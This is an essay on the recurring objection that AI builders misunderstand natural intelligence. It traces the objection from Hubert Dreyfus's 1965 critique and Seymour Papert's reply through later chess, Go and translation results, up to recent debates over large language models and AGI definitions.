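# The objection that AI builders do not understand natural intelligence, and how to judge it

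## What the objection says and why it is hard to test

Since the 1960s, critics of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that particular projects cannot reach general intelligence because their makers misunderstand natural intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised this objection against the programs of the 1960s, and critics today raise it against chatbots. Natural intelligence means the abilities of humans and other animals to perceive, learn, reason and act, and the processes behind those abilities. General intelligence means competence across many kinds of task, including new ones, though people dispute where the threshold lies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that has general intelligence by some stated standard.

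In *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), the linguists Chomsky and Roberts and Watumull, who works in AI, stated the objection unusually plainly, directing it at OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT and its rivals. The human mind, they wrote, looks for explanations. Someone who drops an apple can report that it fell, and can also say that it would not have fallen without gravity. They argued that machine learning only describes and predicts, without proposing causes. They added that a child works out a grammar from very little speech, whereas ChatGPT takes in hundreds of terabytes of data. They concluded that the hoped-for breakthrough cannot come while programs of this type dominate the field, however useful they are for writing code or finding rhymes.

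### The argument in four steps

Without its particulars, the argument runs like this:

1. Natural intelligence has some feature F.
2. F is necessary for general intelligence (the necessity premise).
3. This design lacks F and cannot acquire it.
4. So this design will not reach general intelligence.

For Chomsky and his co-authors, F is the capacity to explain, which includes saying what could and could not be the case. Other critics choose a different F. Benjamin Riley, founder of Cognitive Resonance, argued in The Verge's *Large language mistake* that human thinking is largely independent of language, so a machine that models language is modelling the wrong thing. The computer scientist Peter Denning, whose book *Turing's Mistake* is the subject of InternetUA's *ШІ ніколи не стане людиною* (2026), picks tacit knowledge, such as what a great violinist's skill feels like, which the violinist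 cannot put into words for a pupil. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) traces the present limits of chatbots to their lack of a body and apparent lack of awareness.

These are different claims, and evidence for one is mostly not evidence for the others. This matters when critics cite one another's agreement. Slashdot excerpted a 2025 press report on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, an academic society, in which more than three-quarters of respondents thought current methods unlikely to lead to AGI. The figure shows how many respondents accepted something like step 4 at that time, but not whether they had the same F in mind, or any F.

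Step 4 follows logically from steps 2 and 3 alone. Critics use what they know about natural minds as evidence for the necessity premise. Humans are the best-known case of general intelligence and they have F, so perhaps F produces that intelligence. This is a reasonable way to form a hypothesis, but it is weak evidence that nothing else could produce general intelligence.

Flight shows that one step of the argument can be false even when the others are true. A critic reasoning from birds could correctly say that birds flap their wings and that a fixed-wing aeroplane cannot, but would be wrong to say that flying requires flapping, because the aeroplane flies.

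The claim about the machine can also be mistaken. Anything, including a bird, needs an upward force equal to its weight to stay level in the air. A critic who concluded that a helicopter lacks this force because it has no fixed wings would be wrong only about the helicopter, whose spinning blades supply it.

It is harder for a critic to be wrong only about nature, while being right about what the goal requires and what the design lacks. Suppose the goal is to reach the Moon, and a critic says that geese fly by rocket thrust, that reaching the Moon takes rocket thrust, and that a hot-air balloon has none. The claim about geese is false, but the balloon still won't reach the Moon. This example works only because the goal is beyond what geese can do. If the goal is something humans can already do, whatever is necessary for it must be present in humans. So a builder who shows that a critic is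 wrong about the brain has not yet shown that the design will work.

Riley's argument is a good test case for this because its first step looks sound. Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that people with brain damage can lose the ability to understand or speak words and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google whom Musser interviewed, disputes a later step. He argues that predicting the next word of a text well requires a good deal of knowledge about the world, and that the resulting programs show no clean separation between language and reasoning. If he is right, a machine can acquire through language abilities that don't depend on language in humans. More facts about human brain damage would not settle that disagreement, because it is about the machine.

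### The designs, and how to tell what they lack

Step 3 refers to a design, and critics have raised the objection against very different designs. Symbolic AI, the main approach from the 1950s to the 1980s, consists of programs that apply explicit rules to symbols. A programmer might write a rule that a patient with a fever and a certain rash may have measles, and the program would chain such rules together to reach a diagnosis. People supply all of the program's knowledge in a form that people can read.

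A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some connections more weight than others, and passes on a result. A training procedure feeds the network examples and, after each batch, adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error, so nobody writes the rules by hand. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the approach, describes such networks in Communications of the ACM as function approximators, which learn to produce roughly the right output for a given input.

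A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text. Given a passage split into words and word fragments, it outputs probabilities for what comes next. Developers usually train it further on feedback about its answers, and often on images too. ChatGPT and its competitors run on LLMs. Marcus considers an LLM an extremely good approximation of how humans use language.

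To decide whether any of these designs lacks F, we have to distinguish performance, which is what a system does on a given test, from competence, which is the ability the test is meant to reveal. In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof, but he was responding to small unintended movements by the people asking the questions. He failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), argues that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and proposes adapting those that psychologists use with babies and animals, who cannot explain themselves either. A system can also fail a test of an ability it has. A child who can subtract may fail a subtraction test because the instructions were confusing, and a critic who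 treats every error by a machine as proof of a missing ability overlooks this possibility.

### Three conclusions that critics run together

Critics who accept the four steps tend to draw more than one conclusion from them:

- The machine does not work like a mind.
- The machine will not perform like one.
- No machine of this kind ever could.

Chomsky and colleagues cover all of these in a few lines. They write that the breakthrough "has not and will not" occur, and then add "cannot". They observe that the programs "differ profoundly from how humans reason and use language" and infer "ineradicable defects". That inference is valid only with the necessity premise, which they assert more than they argue for.

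The claim that a machine works differently from a mind is about mechanism, and many people who expect AI to succeed happily accept it. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) is an example. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (Eikelboom, 2021) treats human intelligence as one of many possible forms of general intelligence. According to Scienceline's *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves* (2017), the astronomer Janna Levin asked a panel of AI researchers how anyone could make an artificial mind without understanding the human one. The researchers took it for a trick question because they did not think perfectly imitating the brain was the way to do it.

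Strong evidence about how a system works can still be a poor guide to how well it performs. Chomsky and his co-authors claim that languages no human could acquire are as easy for LLMs to learn as ordinary ones. If that were true, it would be good evidence that LLMs don't learn as children do, but it would give no reason to expect them to be bad at English.

A forecast about performance needs a different kind of support, and it can turn out to be wrong. The same essay suggests that a program may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to people, when it means that there is no point in talking to him. Anyone can test this on a chatbot, and current ones interpret the sentence correctly. That counts against the forecast and the reasoning about syntax behind it, but it doesn't show whether chatbots interpret the sentence the way people do.

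The claim that no machine of this kind ever could is much stronger, since it covers machines that nobody has built. One clear success would refute it, but a list of failures, however long, cannot establish it. Establishing it requires a principle that holds for every machine of this kind, and a definition of the kind that makes clear when a modified machine no longer belongs to it.

Some critics use the comparison with flight to support the objection. A writer in The Conversation points out that a computed model of flight does not fly, and that a computed model of fire burns nothing. That is true, but the argument applies poorly to work whose product is information, because a sum worked out by a computer is still a sum and a proof found by a computer is still a proof. The argument has more force for consciousness, and the philosopher Dorothea Olkowski makes a related one in *The brain is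 not a computer*. She holds that consciousness arises in the brainstem and depends on body chemistry and emotion. Even if she is right, nothing follows about what a machine can do unless competence requires consciousness.

### Why the objection is hard to judge

The objection is hard to test partly because "general intelligence" has no agreed definition, so the parties can disagree about what would count as failing to reach it. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two definitions that OpenAI has used: systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", from its charter, and systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asks which humans the second definition refers to, what the systems are smarter at, and with which tools. Some researchers have tried to base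 definitions on psychology instead, but those are disputed too.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no one-sentence definition can work. "Human-level" fails because people differ enormously and nobody has fixed the tasks or the resources for the comparison. "Solves any problem" fails because mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems, and once you restrict the problems, the restriction is doing all the defining. "Can learn anything" runs into theorems which show that, averaged over every possible world, no learning method beats any other. Majumdar's alternative is to state the terms of the comparison openly:

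$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[\Pi(\tau,A;B)]$$

Here A is the system, B is its budget of resources such as computing power and time, τ is a task, and μ is a distribution that sets how often each task comes up. Π is the score on a task, and the whole expression is the average score. The choice of μ can decide whether a system counts as general. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on written tasks and 0.3 on physical ones. Its average is 0.78 if four tasks in five are written, but 0.42 if four in five are physical. With a pass mark of 0.7, the same system would count as general only in the first case.

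The choice of tasks directly affects the necessity premise. Some kind of body is necessary almost by definition if the list includes folding laundry, but may not be necessary at all if the list consists of office work on a computer. A critic and a builder who have not agreed on a list can each be right about their own. Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its generality. In Majumdar's view, human competence depends on the mix of tasks too, so this weakness would not be unique to machines.

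No one has a complete theory of the human mind against which to check either side. Pothos and Widdows review more than a century of rival accounts from psychology. Charles Spearman proposed one general factor plus specific ones in 1904, Louis Thurstone replaced these with seven primary abilities in 1938, and later psychologists have appealed to processing speed, working memory or several separate intelligences. An ACM Queue article critical of LLMs concedes that no comprehensive theory explains what intelligence is or how it emerges. Even a model that predicts brain activity well may not help, because neuroscientists disagree about whether such models explain how brains work (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026).

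A critic who says that builders misunderstand the mind is therefore relying on a partial theory that other experts may reject. Chomsky and his co-authors appealed to "the science of linguistics", but Aaronson, in *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, quotes Christopher Manning, a linguistics professor who thought Chomsky was trying to block exciting new approaches. A builder who dismisses F is also guessing, and has less to say about F than the critic does.

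The design can be as unclear as the mind. If it exists only as a proposal, there is no behaviour to test, and if the proposal is vague, its author can add whatever the critic says is missing. Finished products can be unclear too. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that outsiders knew little about how it worked. Current LLMs can also use other programs to compensate for their weaknesses, as Musser points out. Whether an LLM with a calculator and a database attached is still the design that critics said could not succeed is partly a question of labels, but a good deal of money and argument depends on the answer.

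Partial success makes the objection harder to test, because both sides can claim it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the point at which AGI was created. Marcus found the same release "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had campaigned for nearly a decade for symbolic world models and Astra built them. These are internal representations in explicit symbols that let a system predict what would happen if things were different. Both readings are possible because neither man based his on a test he had fixed beforehand. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that Brockman neither defined AGI nor set a threshold for it. Marcus had made a bet on ten tasks with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024, and they specified that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. But he drew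 his vindication from the way Astra solved a different set of puzzles, and as far as he knew no AI had yet managed any of the ten tasks. A result that is about equally probable whether the critic is right or wrong has a likelihood ratio near one, and should not change anyone's view much.

People on both sides also had something to lose. Jensen Huang, who announced that "AGI has arrived" with Astra, runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who offer them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called the term an "irrelevant marketing term". Critics usually have less money at stake, but someone who has said for years that an approach will fail could lose reputation if it succeeds. These interests are a reason to give more weight to predictions that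 people wrote down in advance than to their later accounts of what a result meant, though having an interest doesn't show that someone is wrong.

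## Dreyfus against the artificial intelligence of the 1960s

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist who had helped to found the field of AI, gave a talk containing four predictions that anyone could check against a calendar. He said that within ten years:

1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
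3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like.

Eight years later, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) compared these predictions with what programs could do. According to Brey (2001), he had come to the subject while teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), when his students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete. They said that Marvin Minsky's laboratory at MIT was on the way to building a machine that could know and perceive. Dreyfus's brother Stuart worked with computers at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its work on AI.

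### The record by 1965

Dreyfus found that work in every area he examined began with quick success and confident forecasts, then made very little progress. Chess was the most embarrassing case. A program written at Los Alamos in 1956 played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board and beat a beginner. Simon and his colleagues Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw announced a more elaborate program in 1958. In its last official game, in October 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus concluded that after nine years of work, machines still played badly, though now on a full-sized board.

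Some programs had done better. Arthur Samuel's checkers (draughts) program had beaten a former champion of Connecticut. The Logic Theorist, another program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, had used heuristics (rules of thumb for deciding what to try next) to prove 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise that derives mathematics from logic. But the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics, so the more human-looking method was not obviously the better one. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems of school geometry, forecast in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus reported that this deadline had passed.

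Five US government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation over ten years, and the work had mainly produced a better understanding of how hard translation was. Pattern recognition programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but with few exceptions a programmer had to tell them which features of a letter to look for.

All this was good evidence that Simon would miss his deadline, at least for chess and mathematics, and he did. It was much weaker evidence about why he missed it. A field can stall because its goal is impossible for its machines, or because the machines are small and the field is ten years old. Dreyfus needed a reason to favour the first explanation, and he looked for one in natural intelligence.

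### Three things that people do

Researchers at the time assumed that people solve problems by going through explicit steps, most of them unconscious. Dreyfus thought that people avoid many of these steps by processing information in three ways that programs did not.

He called one of them fringe consciousness, the awareness of things outside the focus of attention, such as a ticking clock that you notice only when it stops. His main evidence was a transcript, published by Newell and Simon, of a chess player thinking aloud. The player notices that an opposing rook is undefended, then works out move by move how to exploit this. Dreyfus called this move-by-move work "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it, but he asked what had made the player look at the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions per move, so the player had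 not consciously checked everything. Dreyfus argued that unconscious search was not a good explanation either. If it was fast and accurate, the player had no reason to switch to slow conscious search halfway through, and if it was poor, a conscious version of the same thing would be no use. He concluded that the player "zeroed in" on the rook because the rest of the board, without being examined piece by piece, made that area look promising.

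This is a fair challenge to Simon's psychology, but the dilemma leaves out a possibility. A fast, rough process might suggest a few candidates and a slow, careful one might then check them, which is a sensible way for a brain or a machine to divide the work.

The second human ability was telling the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon devised a program that planned its proofs in logic. They sorted its twelve operations into eight essential ones, which change an expression a lot (turning "P or P" into "P"), and four inessential ones, which change it slightly (turning "P or Q" into "Q or P"). The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the inessential differences, then filled in the details. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had done the sorting before the program ran. This is probably his best observation about any particular program, because the sorting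 was the part that took insight.

The third was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" asks a child in a crowd to stay close, but to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos it might mean a mile away. Listeners narrow the meaning only as far as the situation requires. Dreyfus relied on an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher on machine translation, in which a boy finds the toy box he has been looking for and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that "pen" means a playpen here, because a toy box would not fit in a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel said that no existing or imaginable program could enable a computer to work this out. He dismissed the idea of giving the computer a universal encyclopedia, because the facts that people know are in a sense infinite.

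Dreyfus thought that recognising a face or a painter's style needs all three abilities together. He borrowed the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that family members can resemble one another without all sharing any one trait. If so, there will always be new cases that don't fit the list of traits a program checks.

### Four areas of intelligent activity

Dreyfus did not say that computers could do nothing. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and gave a forecast for each:

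| Area | Examples | Suitable programs | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic: meaning and context do not matter | Mazes solved by trial and error; word-by-word translation; memory games | Decision trees, searches through lists | Can be programmed |
| II. Non-formal: depends on meaning and context that nobody has spelled out | Riddles; translating natural language; recognising varied and distorted patterns | None | Cannot be programmed |
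| III. Simple formal: exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Noughts and crosses; checkers; theorems in mathematics where a mechanical procedure can settle every question; reading a typed page | A guaranteed procedure, or a search of limited size | Can be programmed; more progress to come |
| IV. Complex formal: exact rules, but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess; Go; theorems in mathematics where no such procedure exists; complex patterns in noise | Search, with heuristics for discarding branches | Can be programmed only to a small extent |

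In Dreyfus's version of the four-step argument, F is the set of three human abilities. The necessity premise applies only to Areas II and IV, and the design that lacks F is the digital computer. This version is more specific than most, which makes it easier to test.

Dreyfus conceded that the brain obeys physics, and therefore that a digital computer with enough memory and time could in principle simulate it. He replied that nobody knew the equations and that solving them would take far too long. His objection to digital computers was therefore partly practical, but for Area II he also argued that any program that tried to match everyday human performance would contain a contradiction.

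Dreyfus gave three versions of this. The first concerns betting on horses. A jockey's quarrel with the owner, or a horse's allergy to goldenrod, might decide a race, and a machine must either check an endless list of such facts or leave some out. The second concerns planning. A program that has to decide which facts matter needs another program to specify how to decide, and so on without end. The third concerns context, and he developed it in most detail for chess.

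### The argument about danger

A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end, so it has to judge positions along the way. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited an early anthology of AI papers, had remarked that a programmer would first have to specify the meaning of words such as "danger". Dreyfus argued that this could not be done well:

1. A piece is not in danger merely because an enemy piece attacks it. It also matters whether another piece defends it, and whether capturing it would expose the attacker to check or to a forced mate.
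2. If the capture leads to an exchange, it matters who is ahead, what stage the game has reached and who has the initiative.
3. So the more exact the definition of danger, the more of the whole position it has to take in.
4. At some point the definition will use notions, such as the possibility of a forced mate, that themselves depend on which pieces are in danger. The definition has become a circle.
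5. The programmer can avoid the circle by ignoring indirect consequences, and the program will play crudely. Or the programmer can include them all, and the program will go round in a loop and never move.
6. A human player escapes because the player's idea of danger is adjustable. It becomes as precise as the decision requires and no more. A digital computer "by definition lacks this ambiguity tolerance".

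Newell, Shaw and Simon had taken the crude option. Their program valued an exchange as if it had no indirect consequences, such as uncovering an attack by another piece.

The weak steps are the last two. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered them in a furious draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He observed that mutual dependence is harmless in ordinary algebra. In the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, each unknown depends on the other, but a schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also often define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of n (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n) is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. This definition does not loop, because each step refers to a smaller number until it reaches 0, whose factorial is given.

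Chess programs use the same device. Let e(p) be a crude score for a position p, such as a count of the pieces, from the point of view of the player who is about to move. For a game that has not ended, define

$$V_0(p)=e(p),\qquad V_d(p)=\max_{m}\left[-V_{d-1}(p_m)\right]$$

where p_m is the position after move m, and the minus sign is there because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. The value at depth d depends on values at depth d − 1, never on itself, and the chain stops after d steps. A threatened piece shows up as a drop in V without anyone having defined danger. A larger d captures more indirect consequences and takes more time. Dreyfus had presented crude play and an endless loop as the only two options, when they are the ends of a scale. He also admitted that he did not know how complete the definition would have to be for a program to play good or even mediocre chess,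 so the argument could not have told anyone where programs would stop improving.

### The rest of Papert's reply

Papert separated three claims that Dreyfus kept using to support one another: that computers have some limit, that AI research had stagnated, and that programs had already come close to the limit. Each claim needs its own evidence. A proof that a limit exists somewhere would not help a researcher decide whether to build a translator. Showing stagnation requires a measure of progress, and Dreyfus had relied mostly on early papers from an anthology. Papert compared this with judging aeronautics by how many whole aeroplanes each scientist had built, after the field had moved on to separate problems of metal and mathematics.

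Papert also complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm for the failure of all. Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a list only by reading the whole list. Papert replied that nobody reads a telephone directory that way, because it is in alphabetical order. In a later paper, Dreyfus noted that an MIT robot took minutes to pick up a block and concluded that the prospects for a ping-pong-playing machine were poor. Papert explained that the researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to change. The robot's time fell by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press.

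Papert's criticism that Dreyfus ignored quantity has held up best. Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, but never asked what a machine with a million times the capacity might do. He put checkers in Area III and chess in Area IV, a division that depended on numbers he did not work out. He wrote that a checkers program could explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves. With only five possible moves at each turn, there are 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. At one microsecond each, a program would need three years to choose one move. Papert gave plausible averages of about 7 legal moves per turn for checkers and 30 for chess, so looking six turns ahead means about 118,000 sequences in checkers and 729 million in chess. A computer about 6,200 times faster could search the chess sequences in the time the slower one takes to search the checkers sequences.

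Papert also accused Dreyfus of overstating human ability when comparing people with machines. A machine betting on horse races will overlook some relevant facts, but so will every punter. If "intelligence" means never overlooking anything relevant, computers can't have it, but people don't have it either. If it means ordinary human competence, the argument about infinite facts doesn't show that machines lack it. Papert said that Dreyfus used the superhuman meaning when proving his theorem and the ordinary meaning when criticising AI.

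Some of Dreyfus's accusations of bad faith were careless. He suggested that a 1962 article by Simon misled readers about how well machines could play chess. According to Papert, the article was about rules that human subjects followed to find winning combinations. Four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon published a frank account of how mediocre chess programs were. Dreyfus quoted that account elsewhere in his paper.

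Papert had a stake in the dispute and overstated his case. He listed programs that already handled context and ambiguity: one solved algebra problems stated in English, another solved geometric analogies, and a third picked out separate solid objects in a line drawing. These programs refute the claim that no program could use an expectation about the whole to interpret the parts. But each worked in a tiny world that its programmer had prepared, which was Dreyfus's complaint. Papert also mocked "romantic" researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Today's neural networks, whose connection strengths start out random and change with training, resemble those machines more than the programs he defended. He was right, though, that a truly intelligent system would have to be large, and that one programmer with limited access to a computer was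 unlikely to build it.

### Dreyfus plays a computer

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play against Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost in 37 moves, according to the game list in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game under a line from his 1965 paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

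Dreyfus was right about the wording, and later accounts have treated him unfairly. Chess.com's *MacHack Attack* says he asserted that no program could defeat even a ten-year-old, but he had only reported that a ten-year-old beat one. Mac Hack's win over him was also not much of a feat. *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) notes that he called himself a rank amateur, and CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, reports Greenblatt's comment that Dreyfus was not a particularly good player.

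Mac Hack's general strength is better evidence than this one game. It earned a rating of about 1600 in human tournaments, which Communications of the ACM equates with a good high-school player. Computer History Museum's *Getting Going* says that Greenblatt, a keen player, improved the program by adding fifty heuristics based on his knowledge of the game. Two years earlier, Dreyfus had written that nobody had found heuristics that cut down the search without also discarding good moves. Greenblatt's were not perfect, but they were good enough for respectable chess. Papert argued that if Dreyfus denied that Mac Hack was a significant development, then by "significant" he meant something like world-class play, and researchers who hoped for ordinary competence were not deluded. If Dreyfus accepted that it was significant, Papert said, his way of locating the boundary had failed.

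### What happened to each claim

By Simon's deadline in November 1967, no computer was close to winning the chess championship or had proved an important new theorem, so Dreyfus had been right to doubt both forecasts. The predictions about music and psychology are harder to judge, because they depend on what critics would accept and on what counts as a theory in the form of a program. Dreyfus's longer-range claims about digital computers turned out to be wrong.

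In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by two wins to one with three draws (Washington Examiner, *Be Afraid*, 1997). This was thirty years later than Simon had predicted. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year earlier he had told an AI class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, so it did not play the way either Simon or Dreyfus thought people play. This supports Dreyfus on human psychology but refutes his view that computers would make only limited progress in chess.

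Dreyfus later described chess differently. In *Watson Still Can't Think*, Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) treated it as a narrow domain where winning is all that matters and the computer's makers have programmed it to win. They also grouped Deep Blue's brute force with the methods that had succeeded at checkers. In 1965 Dreyfus had given chess its own area because he thought those methods would not carry over to it. The later description may well be the better one, but it came after Deep Blue's win. Ten years after that win, the philosopher Daniel Dennett called such excuses pathetic in *Higher Games*, published in MIT Technology Review.

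Go has many more possible moves than chess, and brute force had never produced a strong player. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and then searched ahead among the suggestions. In his table, Dreyfus had prescribed "global intuition and detailed counting out" for games of this kind, and he had thought that only a person could supply the intuition. His phrase is a reasonable description of AlphaGo if a network's rapid judgement counts as intuition.

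**Translation.** Programs based on dictionaries and grammar rules remained poor for decades, largely for the reasons that Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus gave. Systems trained on large collections of translated text did much better, and current LLMs translate ordinary prose well. They also correctly interpret "pen" as a playpen in Bar-Hillel's example about John's toy box. The networks learned enough from text to get such cases right without anyone writing down that writing pens are smaller than toy boxes.

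On pattern recognition, Dreyfus was less perceptive than the researchers he was criticising. Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser had written that the main obstacle was that programs could not find their own features. Dreyfus thought this diagnosis was too optimistic and hid deeper problems. Neural networks that learn their own features from millions of photographs transformed the field after 2012, and digital computers now recognise faces in varied light and from varied angles. One of his smaller claims had failed much sooner. In a well-known illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, and Dreyfus said that a machine scanning the lines would register them as equal. Papert replied that some existing programs already erred in the same direction as people.

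In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Simon's prediction came true decades late. These proofs clearly count against Dreyfus, whose Area IV included proofs in branches of mathematics that no mechanical procedure can settle completely.

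### A good diagnosis and a bad prohibition

The 1965 paper was largely right that programs built from explicit rules would break down wherever relevance and context matter, because nobody can write all the rules. This held for symbolic AI long after 1965. But the paper also claimed, wrongly, that digital computers could not do such work at all and that researchers must wait for machines of an entirely different sort.

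Dreyfus slid from one to the other because he considered only two ways of using a digital computer. It could follow explicit rules about the task, or it could solve the physical equations of the brain. A neural network does neither. The computer follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but those are not rules about chess or English. Papert came close to this point when he accused Dreyfus of punning on "determinate", since x + y is definite as a string of symbols even while its value is still open. Dreyfus had also argued that every word in a sentence must be made definite before any word can be, but an LLM makes all of them more definite together. It represents each word as a long list of numbers and repeatedly revises every list in light of the surrounding words.

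The option already existed in a limited form. Frank Rosenblatt had demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network, in 1958, but Dreyfus's bibliography does not include it. Dreyfus noted that people learn Area II skills from examples rather than rules, as neural networks do. But he argued that appealing to learning could not avoid the problem, because learning a language already requires the three human abilities.

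A defender of Dreyfus could say that a neural network is a different sort of computer. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a machine that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and a trained network fits that description quite well. This supports part of his advice but not his conclusion, because he asked for "non-digital automata" and the networks run on digital chips.

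His later work moved towards the more defensible claim. He expanded the paper into *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), revised it in 1979 and reissued it in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. The last edition has a chapter on the programs of 1962 to 1967, a period that Papert had accused him of neglecting. In an essay, Dreyfus and his brother described two rival research programmes that began in the 1950s, one using computers to manipulate symbols and the other using them to model the brain. Both used digital computers, so the distinction that mattered was now between kinds of program.

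### Later verdicts

According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Dreyfus said in 2007 that he had won the argument. If the argument was about symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence, he had a good case. But Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov by then, and machines would later succeed at most of what he had placed in Area II.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged Dreyfus's 1965 paper by what people could have known when it appeared. They classed him as an intelligent outsider with no relevant expertise, whose claims contradicted the experts and rested mainly on his own judgement. A reader in 1965 would have been justified in finding him implausible. But they found his predictions "astoundingly prescient", and often right for the right reasons, as in his account of ambiguity. His main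 fault was to push his predictions to extremes. He wrote that AI's limit might be near, and he did not foresee that researchers would invent new methods. They gave no weight to his later statement that he had never called AI's achievements impossible, because the original text strongly suggests a limit. They thought that the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have become less certain and watched whether the cycle of success, excitement and difficulty continued.

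When the authors posted this assessment on an online forum, one reader compared Dreyfus to a stopped clock. If three-quarters of the people in a dataset belong to group A, a program that always answers "A" will be right 75 per cent of the time, and a cleverer program is an improvement only if it beats that. The reader said that Dreyfus always answers "never", so we can learn nothing from him about making better predictions. A defender replied that the paper was worth studying because it had given specific reasons for its view at a time when most experts disagreed.

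The reader's standard is a good one, but the description doesn't fit the 1965 paper, in which Dreyfus answered "yes" for two of his four areas and expected more progress in one of them. It is harder to judge how much credit those answers deserve, since they followed the successes and failures he already knew about. His "no" for chess and translation was more accurate than Simon's optimism over ten years, though less accurate over sixty, and a guess that little would happen would have matched it. His reasons were more useful than such a guess because he explained how rule-based translation would go wrong, and a researcher in 1965 could have used them to look for programs that learned what nobody could write down.

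## Fodor and Pylyshyn on neural networks, and the experiments that followed

Neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s, and the next version of the objection came from the side that Dreyfus had argued against. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that the mind works by manipulating symbols, as Newell and Simon had assumed. In their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they argued that neural networks could not be the right account of how people think. "Connectionism" was the usual name for using such networks as models of the mind. They counted the Dreyfus brothers among connectionism's "fan club".

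### The argument from systematicity

Someone who learns a language by memorising a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat, but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that nobody knows their native language this way. Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". They called this property systematicity, and argued that thought must have it too, because understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses. They expected it even of animals, and were willing to bet that you would not usually find one that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse.

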